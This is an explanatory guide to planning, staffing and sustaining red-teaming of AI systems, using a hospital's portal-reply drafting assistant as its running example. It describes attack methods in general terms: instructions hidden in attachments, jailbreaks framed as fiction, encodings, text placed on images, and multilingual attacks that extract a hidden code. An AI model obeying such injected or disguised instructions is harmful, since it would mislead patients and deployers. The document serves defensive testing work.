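# Organising, funding and sustaining red-teaming of AI systems across many uses

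## What extended red-teaming of AI systems is

Red-teaming an AI system is a planned attempt to make it fail or do harm, so that the people responsible for it can fix its faults before someone else finds them. The testers, who can be people, software or both, act as fraudsters and vandals, but also as ordinary users having a bad day, and record what goes wrong. Extended red-teaming repeats this work across the many settings in which people use the system and continues after its release.

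AI red-teaming has no generally accepted definition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, defines it as a structured search for an AI system's weaknesses, which testers often carry out together with its developers. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as evaluation by a third party, which excludes a company's attacks on its own product. NIST's definition fits the practice better: *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, and companies ran five of them on their own models or products. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, objects that people now use the term for every kind of AI testing, and warns that this would leave a legal duty to red-team open to almost any interpretation. The international standards bodies ISO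 and IEC began work on a specification, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, in April 2025. The German standards institute's entry for it, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, still listed it as a project in August 2026.

### An example, and the terms it needs

Hospitals have begun to give clinicians software that drafts replies to messages patients send through an online portal. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafting from 2023 to 2025. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes how one large Dutch hospital used this software in 2024. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sorted each incoming message into one of four classes: general, results, medications or paperwork. The software then combined the written instructions for that class with the patient's message and facts from the chart, such as age,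 allergies and current medicines. A stronger model, GPT-4, used this information to write a draft for the clinician.

In this example, GPT-4 is the *model*, the trained network that turns text into more text. The *application* is everything around the model: the sorting step, the instructions, the link to the chart and the screen on which the clinician edits. OpenAI, which trained the model, is its *developer*. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses a model in a product or service. Epic, whose records software carries the drafts, and the hospital are both deployers. The *deployment context* consists of the application, its users, their languages, the connected tools and the local rules.

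A *safeguard* is any measure meant to stop harmful output or action. The assistant has several. OpenAI trained the model to refuse some requests, the software passes on only selected parts of the chart, and a clinician reads the draft. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as fiction.

*Prompt injection* works through the material a system reads. Somebody hides instructions in a patient's message or an attachment, and the model follows them as if the hospital had written them, because language models are poor at telling instructions from data. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* adds that the hidden text can also arrive through a compromised plug-in, without the user's knowledge. (Usage varies: *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the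 Deployment Life Cycle*, a guide for health systems, also counts commands that a user types in openly.)

A successful attempt of this sort is an anecdote until the testers have documented it, can reproduce it and have judged its severity. It then becomes a *finding*. Because the same input can produce different outputs, testers reproduce a failure by sending the input many times and reporting the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the failure sought.

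### What other kinds of testing would and would not find

A *benchmark* puts a fixed set of questions to every model and scores the answers, which makes models easy to compare. For the hospital, a medical benchmark would show whether the model knows oncology, but probably not whether it recognises and conveys how urgent a case is. *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation run in Boston in 2023, in which six radiation oncologists assessed GPT-4's draft replies for 100 invented scenarios of cancer patients. In 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%) they saw a risk of severe harm if the draft went out unedited, and in one (0.6%) a risk of death. The medicine in these drafts was often sound, and the problem was mostly that the draft misjudged the urgency or failed to get it across.

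GPT-4 is now an old model, but it isn't clear that the weakness has gone away. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations, in which AI drafts often missed clinical context. Someone could build a benchmark for urgency, but only after the problem had been noticed. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Microsoft's account of its own practice, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) write that benchmarks measure known kinds of harm, while red-teaming takes more human effort and can find new ones.

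An *audit* compares a system, and the organisation around it, with requirements fixed beforehand. Auditors at the hospital could establish who approved the assistant, whether clinicians took their training and whether the contract allows chart data to leave the hospital. They would not find the message that causes a faulty draft unless the requirements included a test for it. Feffer and colleagues also repeat an earlier warning that people who mistake a red team for an audit may tell it less about possible weaknesses.

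In a *penetration test*, security specialists try to break into a computer system with the owner's permission. They might get from the portal into the records database through an unpatched component. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an outdated video-processing component that could have let an attacker reach the internal resources of an AI product. But a draft that tells a feverish chemotherapy patient to wait until Monday involves no break-in. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues for widening the test to cover behaviour that defeats the system's purpose, as well as compromised resources.

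*Monitoring* after release tracks real use through logs, user reports and spot checks. It can catch problems that no tester thought of, but only if somebody notices them, which is doubtful in this example. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the design. According to a summary on epocrates, a medical reference service, they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that all but one of the physicians let at least one error through. A hospital that measured quality by how little its clinicians edit would count those unedited drafts as successes.

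A red team would start from the harm, such as a patient with an emergency getting a reassuring reply, and work backwards to what could cause it. It would write messages in which patients play down their symptoms, mention the dangerous one last, or write in a second language. It would also hide instructions in an attachment and check whether the clinician catches the result. Much of this can happen without malice. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when someone works to extract it.

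A red team cannot measure how often a system fails in ordinary use, because it chooses messages that are likely to cause failures. *CART* (2026), a study of automated red-teaming, includes this caveat about its own results. The results of two exercises are also hard to compare, because each team tailors its attacks to the system it is testing.

### From war games to chatbots

The term "red-teaming" comes from the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the use of red for the enemy to a Prussian table-top war game of 1812. The American usage dates from the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators attack classified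 systems as an intruder would. During the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to do much the same job.

The first AI red teams grew out of this security work. Microsoft's team, founded in 2018, looked mainly for conventional security holes and inputs that fool a classifier. In early 2022, OpenAI brought in outside experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2 (*Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, 2024). OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise, and in October 2023 a US presidential order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times.

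Critics think AI red-teaming has lost useful practices from the fields it grew out of, but they differ on which ones. Majumdar and colleagues want to recover the military practice of challenging a plan before anyone builds it, including asking whether the problem needs AI at all; companies now mostly attack finished models. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red-teaming has moved too far from computer security, which has mature tools and also examines the parts of a system that are not AI. A team could do both, for example by questioning the hospital's decision to automate replies and also looking for unpatched servers.

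### Why one test goes out of date

*Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper by the British communications regulator Ofcom, reports that model developers often run a single comprehensive *round* before release. A round is one cycle of testing, from set-up to retest. Other developers repeat the work during development and after launch.

Suppose the message assistant passed such a round a year ago. The model may have changed since then. *AI Assurance* (2026) points out that a system can pass today and fail tomorrow because the provider quietly updated the model, even if the deployer changed nothing. The instructions have very likely changed too. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that refinements to the prompts at a large New York health system raised the use of drafts from 12% to 20%. These improvements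 also mean that clinicians now work with a different system from the one that went live.

Tools and permissions change too. If the hospital lets the assistant book appointments, a hidden instruction can cancel a patient's scan, rather than only spoil a draft. Chen and colleagues also expect clinicians to grow less vigilant as they come to trust the assistant, so the most important safeguard, their vigilance, can weaken without any change to the software. Attackers outside the hospital also learn new methods. Ofcom cites a jailbreak, discovered at Anthropic, that became possible because models could take in much longer inputs.

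Testing before release is still worth doing because no other testing can stop a fault before it reaches a patient. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) says that it identifies some classes of failure but cannot fully anticipate how a system will behave in a complex social setting. OpenAI describes a similar limit in its own red-teaming, which it says captures risk at one moment.

Extended testing must include new attacks, because repeating old tests is not enough to find new faults. *CART* compared a fixed set of attacks with an adaptive procedure, in which each result helps choose the next attack. The adaptive procedure found more failures in every system for which a comparison existed, and the gap was widest for agents, which are systems that act through tools. After a fix or a change, a *retest* repeats the tests that found a fault, to guard against its return.

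Extended red-teaming programmes also test systems in new settings. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that the same model carries far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing, so a test that finds no problems in one context is weak evidence of safety in another. A programme's *coverage* is the share of relevant combinations of context, language and harm that it has tested to a stated depth.

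Red-teaming does not have to be constant after release. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for continuous assurance, distinguishes between calendar-based reviews, continuous monitoring, scheduled challenges and reassessments triggered by events such as a new model version, so most tests would be idle most of the time. The scheme seems sensible but is unproven, and *R-BED* itself calls the benefit of its monitoring plan a hypothesis.

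### The charge of "security theater"

After studying the six AI red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers, Feffer and colleagues criticised the practice as security theater, which is protection that reassures people without making them safer. They found vague goals, and in one exercise, testers who were short of time kept returning to the kind of harm that was easiest to produce. Half of the exercises had published examples of harmful output, but none had a complete account of the cost. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model, and outsiders often could not tell whether the developer had dealt with the problem. The researchers warn that this kind of red-teaming could be reduced to "approval-stamping".

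Feffer and colleagues' criticism is narrower than the slogan suggests. They dispute the idea that red-teaming answers every worry about a model, and they judge only what companies disclosed. They add that in each case the exercise revealed harm that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Releasing a model after red-teaming is not objectionable if the developer fixed the fault first. Ofcom also notes that OpenAI limited the release of Voice Engine, which produces synthetic speech, after small-scale tests showed a high risk of misuse. But experts told Ofcom that some firms are so eager to launch that they skip the repairs altogether. I think the criticism applies in full to a programme that cannot connect its findings to repairs.

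 A programme escapes it by leaving a trail that someone else can check.

Feffer and colleagues ask teams to report at least the resources the exercise used, whether it met goals set beforehand, what repairs followed, and what other evaluations the system has had. They also want teams to name the significant risks they knowingly left unaddressed. Majumdar and colleagues further ask for proof that the fixes work and have not introduced new problems, and they call red-teaming without this cycle of fixing and checking a "performative exercise".

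*R-BED* adds the rule that a claim about a failure rate counts only if the testers set a threshold before testing and the upper bound of the result is at or below it. Suppose the hospital claims that its assistant misses the urgency in no more than 1% of urgent messages, and testers try 100 urgent messages, drawn at random from real traffic, without a single miss. The claim still fails at the usual 95% confidence, because a true miss rate of 3% would produce the same result about one time in twenty (0.97 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.05). Testers would need about 300 messages without a miss to support the claim.

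### The decisions a programme has to make

Early choices in a programme determine how much later ones cost. A programme first decides which contexts and harms to test, how often, and after which changes. Next it decides who tests. Testers can include its own staff, outside experts, a government body, members of the public who respond to a *bug bounty* (a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid findings), and *independent evaluators* (outside organisations that test a system and reach their own conclusions, sometimes with staff embedded inside the developer). Outsiders then need access, rules on what they may publish, and often a *safe harbour* (a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith within stated rules).

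The next decisions are how to recruit and pay testers, how to protect them from the material they handle, how to split the work between people and software, and how to run each round, including who must fix each problem found and who retests it. The budget comes last and determines whether there will be a second year. A hospital can make many of these decisions itself, but its testers' access depends on OpenAI, which controls the model, and Epic, which controls much of the application.

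## Deciding what to test, where and how often

A hospital can test a single message assistant fairly thoroughly, but a hospital group with a dozen AI applications and patients who write in four languages cannot test them all as thoroughly, because the number of combinations grows faster than any team can. The group needs a list of everything it could test, an order of priority, a number of attempts large enough to give a useful result, and rules for when to test again.

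### Building the grid

The team starts its list of what to test by writing down the full deployment context of each application, including what the software can read and what it can do without approval. For each context, the team also notes who could get hurt and how. In a medical setting, for example, a patient's emergency may be mistaken for a routine case, her diagnosis may reach her employer, or a clinician may sign a note that contains an invented allergy.

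Bullwinkel and colleagues argue for starting from the harm because a team that starts from attack strategies is less likely to find anything that matters outside the test. They describe each attack by the system, the person the tester is playing, the technique, the weakness and the impact. They also advise against tests that a system is not capable of failing. For example, a small model that cannot read base64, a way of encoding text as strings of letters and digits, will not follow instructions hidden in it.

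The people who list the harms should know the setting. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organised a red-teaming challenge on cultural bias in language models in November 2024. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), experts from nine Asian countries prepared for it in two online workshops. IMDA asked them for at least ten examples of bias, gave them nine categories adapted from a benchmark about American society, and had them vote on the categories that worried them most at home. The Indian participants put caste first and the South Koreans chose physical appearance as one of their three choices, though neither was among the nine categories. The Vietnamese raised bias against the young.

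Contexts, languages and harms form a grid with one cell for each combination, such as "portal message drafts, Turkish, missed emergency". The team deletes the cells that cannot occur, such as those in which an application with no access to the calendar cancels a scan.

The evidence is mostly against shrinking the grid further by testing one application in English and assuming that the rest behave the same way.

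### How far results carry over

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Stanford-led workshop where 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals stress-tested ChatGPT. Each group had at least one physician and one computer scientist or engineer. The groups wrote questions that a clinician might really ask, and the organisers told them to avoid obvious provocations. The researchers put the 376 prompts to three versions of ChatGPT from late 2023, and later to GPT-4o. Two medically trained reviewers judged each answer, with a third to break ties. The reviewers found 303 of the 1,504 answers (20.1%) inappropriate.

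The failure rate varied only moderately between tasks, from 16.1% for treatment plans to 23.9% for fact-checking. The kind of failure varied much more. Of the inappropriate treatment plans, 45.8% could have harmed a patient if followed, compared with 7.5% of the inappropriate answers in fact-checking. Privacy failures made up 25.9% of the inappropriate answers about communicating with patients, but only 5.6% of those about treatment. A team that tested only fact-checking would have estimated the overall failure rate fairly well but misjudged the kinds of harm. Some of these percentages are based on few answers (the 25.9% is 15 out of 58), all prompts were in English, and the models are now old, so the differences between tasks are more useful than the rates themselves.

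Small changes in a request also affected the models' answers. The models said it was inappropriate to leave a patient's health information in a public space, but GPT-4 wrote a letter containing a brain cancer diagnosis when a tester asked for one to leave in the lobby of the patient's workplace. In other tests, the researchers changed only the patient's race, gender or name. Plans for White patients who came in after a fall included pain management, while plans for Black patients left it out. A grid that records only the application and the language would not show this difference, so the harms column needs an entry for worse treatment of particular groups.

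The 54 testers in Singapore's challenge worked through the same tasks in English and in a language of their own country, and flagged answers they considered biased. Annotators upheld 49.2% of the flagged answers in English and 67.2% in the other languages. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the percentages cover only the answers that testers chose to flag, and nobody knows how many attempts failed. Testers also wrote different prompts in each language and were probably more inventive in their own. The graders differed too, with IMDA-affiliated staff scoring the English answers and an annotator from each country scoring the rest. IMDA calls the results indicative.

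The second challenge, in January 2026, avoided some of these problems. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), more than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to extract a hidden code from seven simulated applications, which were built in English and then adapted to a regional language. Success no longer depended on anyone's opinion because it meant obtaining the code, and the rates count all attempts.

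| Type of attack | Success in English | Average success in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Phrasing that conceals the intent | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Unusual characters or encodings | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Appeals to authority, politeness or custom | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Wrapping the request in another task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

In these figures, the effect of switching from English to a regional language depended on the type of attack, so they don't support adding a single "language penalty" to English results. One type of attack became more than twice as successful in regional languages, another hardly changed, and appeals to authority and custom worked less often. Attacks also transferred poorly between regional languages. Vietnamese testers quickly found a weakness, but their Vietnamese prompts were less successful on applications in other languages, such as Malay. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red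 Teaming Challenge* (2026), an early summary, reports that one tester needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to get the code in English, but only one simple question in Khmer.

The second challenge also has weaknesses. The applications were simulations, some with deliberately simple defences. The same people attempted the same seven puzzles in both languages, so practice on one version may have helped with the other. Each country used one of two models, which makes differences between countries hard to interpret.

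IMDA staff told GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) about a working chatbot that explains insurance and perks to employees of Kasikornbank, a large Thai bank. Testers questioned it in English, in Thai, in Thai written with Roman letters, and in a mixture of English and Thai. When asked in Thai about the stock exchange, it named specific securities in a way that a reader could take as investment guidance. Someone who considered only the chatbot's purpose would not have listed financial advice as a possible harm. The bank's testers were also right to treat each of the four ways of writing as a separate language, because bilingual staff do write in these ways.

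### Ranking the cells

A team usually can't test the whole grid, so it ranks the cells by severity and exposure. Severity covers how bad the outcome would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how likely someone is to catch the failure before it does harm. Exposure is how often the situation arises. Multiplying a severity score from one to five by the number of uses a month gives a crude ranking that people can debate.

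Multiplying severity by volume ranks small groups of users low, and a team should decide openly whether to accept that. Suppose the portal handles 20,000 messages a month in Dutch and 400 in Arabic. A missed emergency is equally severe in both languages, so the Dutch cell scores 50 times higher. Even if the Arabic drafts failed three times as often, the Dutch ones would still cause about 17 times as many failures. The ranking is correct about total harm, but it leaves Arabic-speaking patients with an untested assistant that may well be worse than the one other patients get.

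The team can correct the ranking in two ways. It can put every cell where a failure could kill someone on the priority list, whatever the volume, and it can reserve a few places for cells drawn at random from the rest of the grid. If the random cells are as bad as the chosen ones, the ranking is wrong and the team has to redo it. Without the random cells, the team would not discover the error, because testers would find faults only where they had decided to look.

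### What a clean result proves

The team then has to decide how many attempts to make for each cell on the list. The hospital needed about 300 messages without a miss to support its claim that the assistant misses at most 1% of urgent messages. The same calculation works for any number of attempts.

Suppose each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no failure in n attempts is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

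(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Raising the number of clean attempts from 300 to 3,000 lowers the bound from 1% to 0.1%.

How reassuring 300 clean attempts are depends on how often people use the system. They don't rule out a failure rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures a day at a million uses a day. A developer who wanted to promise no more than one failure a day at that level of use would need about three million clean attempts. A single failure among 300 attempts raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%.

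The rule also assumes that the attempts are a random sample of the uses whose failure rate the team wants to know. Red-teamers deliberately break this assumption, so Chang and colleagues' 20.1% is not the rate at which clinicians got bad answers from ChatGPT. Testers also build on whatever nearly worked, so their attempts aren't independent, and 300 variations on one idea may provide little more evidence than a handful of separate attempts.

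If a red team finds no failures, that shows only that those testers, with their ideas and the time they had, did not get through. No formula turns this result into a bound on what the next attacker can do, because that attacker is not a random draw from the same group. Sending one message 300 times bounds the failure rate for that message only.

An important cell needs both a random sample of real messages, which gives a failure rate with a valid upper bound, and deliberate attacks, which give examples of the worst that can happen. The team should report the two results separately, because an average of them has no meaning.

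### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A random sample still has to be enormous to catch a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around this that uses near misses. Most tests record only whether a query produced the bad behaviour. But a model that refuses a request 99 times may comply the hundredth time, and some queries come closer than others to producing the behaviour. The researchers call the probability that a given query produces the behaviour the query's elicitation probability.

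Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p for each query in a test set, for instance by sampling many answers to it.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, gives reasons to expect a roughly straight line at this end of the distribution.
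4. Extend the line to the point where the share is 1/n, with n the number of queries expected after release. The score at that point is −(log n + b)/a. Converted back into a probability, it is the forecast for the worst query among n.

The same line also estimates the probability that at least one of the n queries produces a failure, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) across the queries. This probability can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce a failure. For example, a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

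To test this method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to predict the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

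The average error was less impressive, at a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been very far off. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so small absolute errors could produce large ratios, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. Forecasts of this quality can separate a failure that might happen every day from one that might happen once in several years, but they are not precise enough for a guarantee.

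Instead of sampling answers, most of the experiments also measured the model's probability of producing one particular harmful sentence, which outsiders often can't do. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telling keyword. The method then correctly predicted, 75% of the time, when the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts. At 100 answers each, a test set of 1,000 queries produces 100,000 answers to grade, so this kind of sampling is practical only if software can do the grading.

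Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their test queries and later queries came from the same source, that their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model, and that they extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most. The same-source condition probably holds reasonably well for ordinary portal messages, since next month's messages will resemble last month's, but it does not hold for an attacker who studies the assistant and changes tactics. The method therefore helps a team learn more from random samples but does not improve adversarial testing.

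### What the grid costs in working time

The figures in this example are assumed. The hospital group has 12 applications, serves patients in 4 languages and has identified 8 kinds of harm, which makes 384 cells if every combination is possible. It wants 300 attempts in each cell. A tester makes 10 attempts an hour, including reading the answer and recording what happened, and works 1,600 hours a year.

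Ten attempts an hour is a plausible pace for one tester. In Singapore in 2024, 54 testers flagged 2,209 answers in half a day, or about 41 each, which is roughly ten an hour if half a day means four hours. They made more attempts than they flagged, but their work was quicker because they had short conversations with a chatbot and other people did the grading. Testing an application that works through tools would take longer.

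| | All 384 cells | 40 priority cells |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per round | 115,200 | 12,000 |
| Hours per round | 11,520 | 1,200 |
| Person-years per year, with a round every quarter | 28.8 | 3 |
| Coverage at 300 attempts per cell | 100% | 10.4% |

Few hospitals could find 29 people for this, though three is conceivable. But a three-person programme would test only 40 cells by hand, leaving 344, or about 90% of the grid, without any manual testing. Each application has 32 cells, so the programme could cover one application fully and a quarter of a second, or test three or four cells in every application.

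Even within the 40 cells, testing will often miss faults that occur less than 1% of the time. If every cell had a true failure rate of exactly 1%, about two of the 40 would still show no failures in 300 attempts, by chance. The three person-years also exclude a second review of each answer, though Chang and colleagues had at least two reviewers for each one and IMDA found annotation the hardest part of its first challenge.

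The team could instead divide the same 12,000 attempts among all 384 cells, at about 31 each. A cell with no failures would then have an upper bound of around 9% on its failure rate. Thirty-one random attempts are still useful because they have about a 96% chance of catching a fault that appears one time in ten, though they miss a fault that appears one time in a hundred nearly three times out of four. Some of the rates in Singapore's second challenge were around 50%, and a failure of that size would show up in the first few attempts.

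A mixture of the two plans seems better than either alone. The group could use one of its four yearly rounds for a shallow pass over the whole grid and the other three for the priority cells. It would then use the results of the shallow pass to choose the next year's priority cells. This takes the same three person-years. Software can make further attempts in the cells that people don't reach, although its judgements also need checking in each language.

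### When to test again

A change of model should trigger a new test even if the new model is better overall, because an upgrade can break things that used to work and an improved average would hide it. In Chang and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 answered 279 of 376 prompts appropriately. For 81 of those 279 (29%), at least one newer version gave an inappropriate answer, although every newer version had a lower overall failure rate. Part of this is chance, because the researchers compared single answers and the newer versions had more than one opportunity to fail. A team can separate chance from real deterioration by sending each prompt several times before and after the change.

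A change of model is one of several events that can make an old result worthless. Each event affects a different part of the grid, so the team should decide in advance which cells to reopen:

| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The provider changes the model | All priority cells and every earlier finding |
| The deployer edits the instructions or a filter | The priority cells of that application |
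| The application gains a tool, a data source or a permission | The same cells, plus any new harms that have become possible |
| A new group of users or a new language arrives | The new cells, without credit for results in other languages |
| Someone publishes a new kind of attack | The most severe cells where it could work |
| A user reports an incident or a near miss | That cell, and the same harm in other applications |
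| Nothing has happened for three months | The next scheduled round |

If the provider updates the model without telling the team, the team won't know to retest. A contract can require notice. If it doesn't, a small fixed test offers some protection. For example, the team collects 200 messages on which the assistant fails about 20% of the time and sends them every week. Chance alone moves the weekly result by about three percentage points in either direction, so a jump to 30% would be a strong sign that something has changed. Messages that the assistant always handles well are less useful because they reveal only a large deterioration.

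The last row of the table is there because some changes don't trigger a round of testing, such as patients starting to write differently or clinicians no longer reading the drafts closely. The interval between rounds determines how long a resulting fault can last. With 20,000 messages a month, a fault that affects 1% of them and appears the day after a round will spoil about 600 drafts before the next quarterly round. Monthly rounds would reduce that to about 200 but take three times as many hours.

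A change of model means retesting all 40 priority cells, which costs as much as a full round. If a change is due within a few weeks of a scheduled round, the team should run the round after the change, because results for the old model would be out of date almost immediately.

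## Running a red team inside the company

The hospital group could put its three testers in one office or seat each of them with a product group. Testers who sit with a product group learn its software well and hear about changes early. But their manager usually has a launch date to meet, and when they find a weakness in one application, the staff who run the other eleven may never hear about it. A central team can try each new attack on all twelve applications, and its members don't depend on a product manager for promotion. But product groups have to wait for the central team, because they all want the same few people in the weeks before a launch.

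Microsoft uses both arrangements. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the AI Red Team as a central group, independent of the product teams, that tests the company's riskiest systems and models before release. Product teams also test their own systems, with tools and guidance from the AI Red Team. The technology news site SecurityBrief US reports that Microsoft now also has a system called RAMPART, which turns red-team findings into repeatable tests so that a product team can rerun an attack without the people who devised it.

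### How a product joins the queue

A central team needs a rule for choosing its work, or it will end up testing for whichever product manager asks most insistently. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a short set of factual questions that staff answer about a planned release. Software then assigns the release requirements according to its risk. Central teams evaluate the more capable general-purpose models and other high-impact systems, including "sensitive uses", which could affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The hospital's message assistant would very likely qualify as a sensitive use, since a missed emergency can injure a patient.

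This kind of routing depends on honest answers from people who want to launch. A group that describes its booking agent as a search feature will get less scrutiny. Microsoft says it has added quality controls to the process. A red team could also test a few randomly chosen releases rated low-risk each quarter, for the same reason that it tests random cells of the grid.

A central red team has to be selective, as Microsoft's figures show. Its AI Red Team carried out 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. Product groups submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases for expert review before release in 2024, and nearly 2,500 between July 2025 and June 2026. That is very roughly one operation for every 20 to 25 reviews. The ratio is crude because one operation can cover several products, and several reviews can concern the same product. The counts also cover different periods, so they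 don't show whether the red team is keeping up. Still, most releases probably reach customers without a central red-team operation, so the product groups' own testing is very important.

The central team can cover more products by testing the components they share. In 2024 Microsoft's team tested every flagship model that the company added to its Azure OpenAI Service, which customers use to build their own applications. Those customers still have to test their applications, because the results for a model apply only partly to the applications built on it.

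The number of operations is a poor measure of effort, since an operation could mean an afternoon with a chatbot or months with an agent. The total number of safety staff is no better. The Star's *Microsoft boosts responsible AI team from 350 to 400 personnel* (2024) covers everyone who worked on responsible AI in 2023, but little more than half of them may have done so full-time, and the red team is only part of that group. A fair comparison of Microsoft with Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic would need the number of testers at each company, the hours they spend on a release and a record of what happens when they object.

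### How Microsoft's team works

Microsoft's AI Red Team grew out of the company's existing security red teams, and in 2021 it still focused on application security. Its work widened after ChatGPT's release, when Microsoft began connecting language models to search, email and other tools. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that by October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products, and that a growing share of these operations covered harmful content as well as security holes. The volume made purely manual testing impractical, so the team built PyRIT, a free software toolkit for automating attacks.

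The wider scope also called for different people. Tori Westerhoff, who leads the team's operations, studied cognitive neuroscience and worked as a national security consultant. In Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*, she says the neuroscience helped her because attacks on chatbots involve a lot of manipulation, much like attacks on people.

Such a mixed team needs a common format for recording its findings, and Microsoft's team uses its five-part description of attacks. For the message assistant (the system), a report might describe an outsider (the actor) who hides instructions in an attachment (the technique). The model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data (the weakness), so it drafts a reply that sends the patient to a fraudulent website (the impact). Where possible, the team labels techniques with names from two public catalogues of attacks kept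 by MITRE, a US research organisation. The format treats weaknesses and fixes separately, because one attack can exploit several weaknesses and one weakness can need several fixes.

Two operations show how much the work varies. In one, testers talked at length with a chatbot while playing people in distress, such as someone who had lost a relative or was thinking of self-harm. No obvious line separates an adequate reply from a dangerous one, so the team is writing guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines give examples of acceptable and risky replies and rank the possible harm by severity. The other operation, which found the outdated video-processing component, dealt with a familiar fault that had a clear remedy. The engineers installed a secure version and cut the component off from the network so that a similar fault would do less damage.

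Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from this work, most of which affect how a company should staff and organise a team:

| Lesson | Consequence for an internal team |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can do and where people use it | Choose targets by the harm they could cause |
| Simple attacks often work | Hire people who know the application, as well as specialists in attack algorithms |
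| Red-teaming is not benchmarking | Let other staff run the standard question sets |
| Automation widens coverage | Give testers software for repetitive attempts |
| People remain essential | Ask doctors to judge medical answers |
| Harmful content is common but hard to measure | Agree in writing on what counts as harm |
| Language models amplify old security risks and add new ones | Keep conventional security testers on the team |
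| The work is never complete | Budget for repeated rounds |

Red teams can easily neglect simple attacks, because researchers get more credit for elaborate ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 web pages that appeared to have been altered to evade a phishing detector. The attackers had mostly used tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo. In one of Microsoft's own operations, a model usually refused a harmful request typed in the text box but often complied when the testers placed the same words on an image.

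Harmful content is hard to measure, and this affects the red team's relations with product groups. A conventional security fault is usually reproducible and easy to grade. When a chatbot gives one harmful answer, the testers may not know how often it would do so again, why it did so, or whether everyone would call the answer harmful. A product manager under pressure can dispute any of these points, and somebody then has to decide whether the launch goes ahead.

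### Who can delay a release

A red team with the weakest mandate writes a report and hopes that the product group acts on it. With the strongest mandate, the team must approve every product before launch. This veto gives product groups a reason to describe their software in ways that avoid review. It also makes the testers answerable for every delay, so they may object only in the worst cases.

A workable compromise lets the head of the product group launch despite a severe finding, but only after signing a statement that names the risk. A copy goes to an executive who gains nothing from the launch. At the hospital group, that could be the medical director, who should also have the power to stop the release.

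Microsoft separates finding faults from fixing them. Westerhoff compares her team to an indicator light and the product developers to the mechanic. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the red team only identifies risks, while product teams have the resources to deal with them. Microsoft Research says Westerhoff's work directly informs the company's top executives, which gives the team someone else to turn to when a product manager is reluctant to act.

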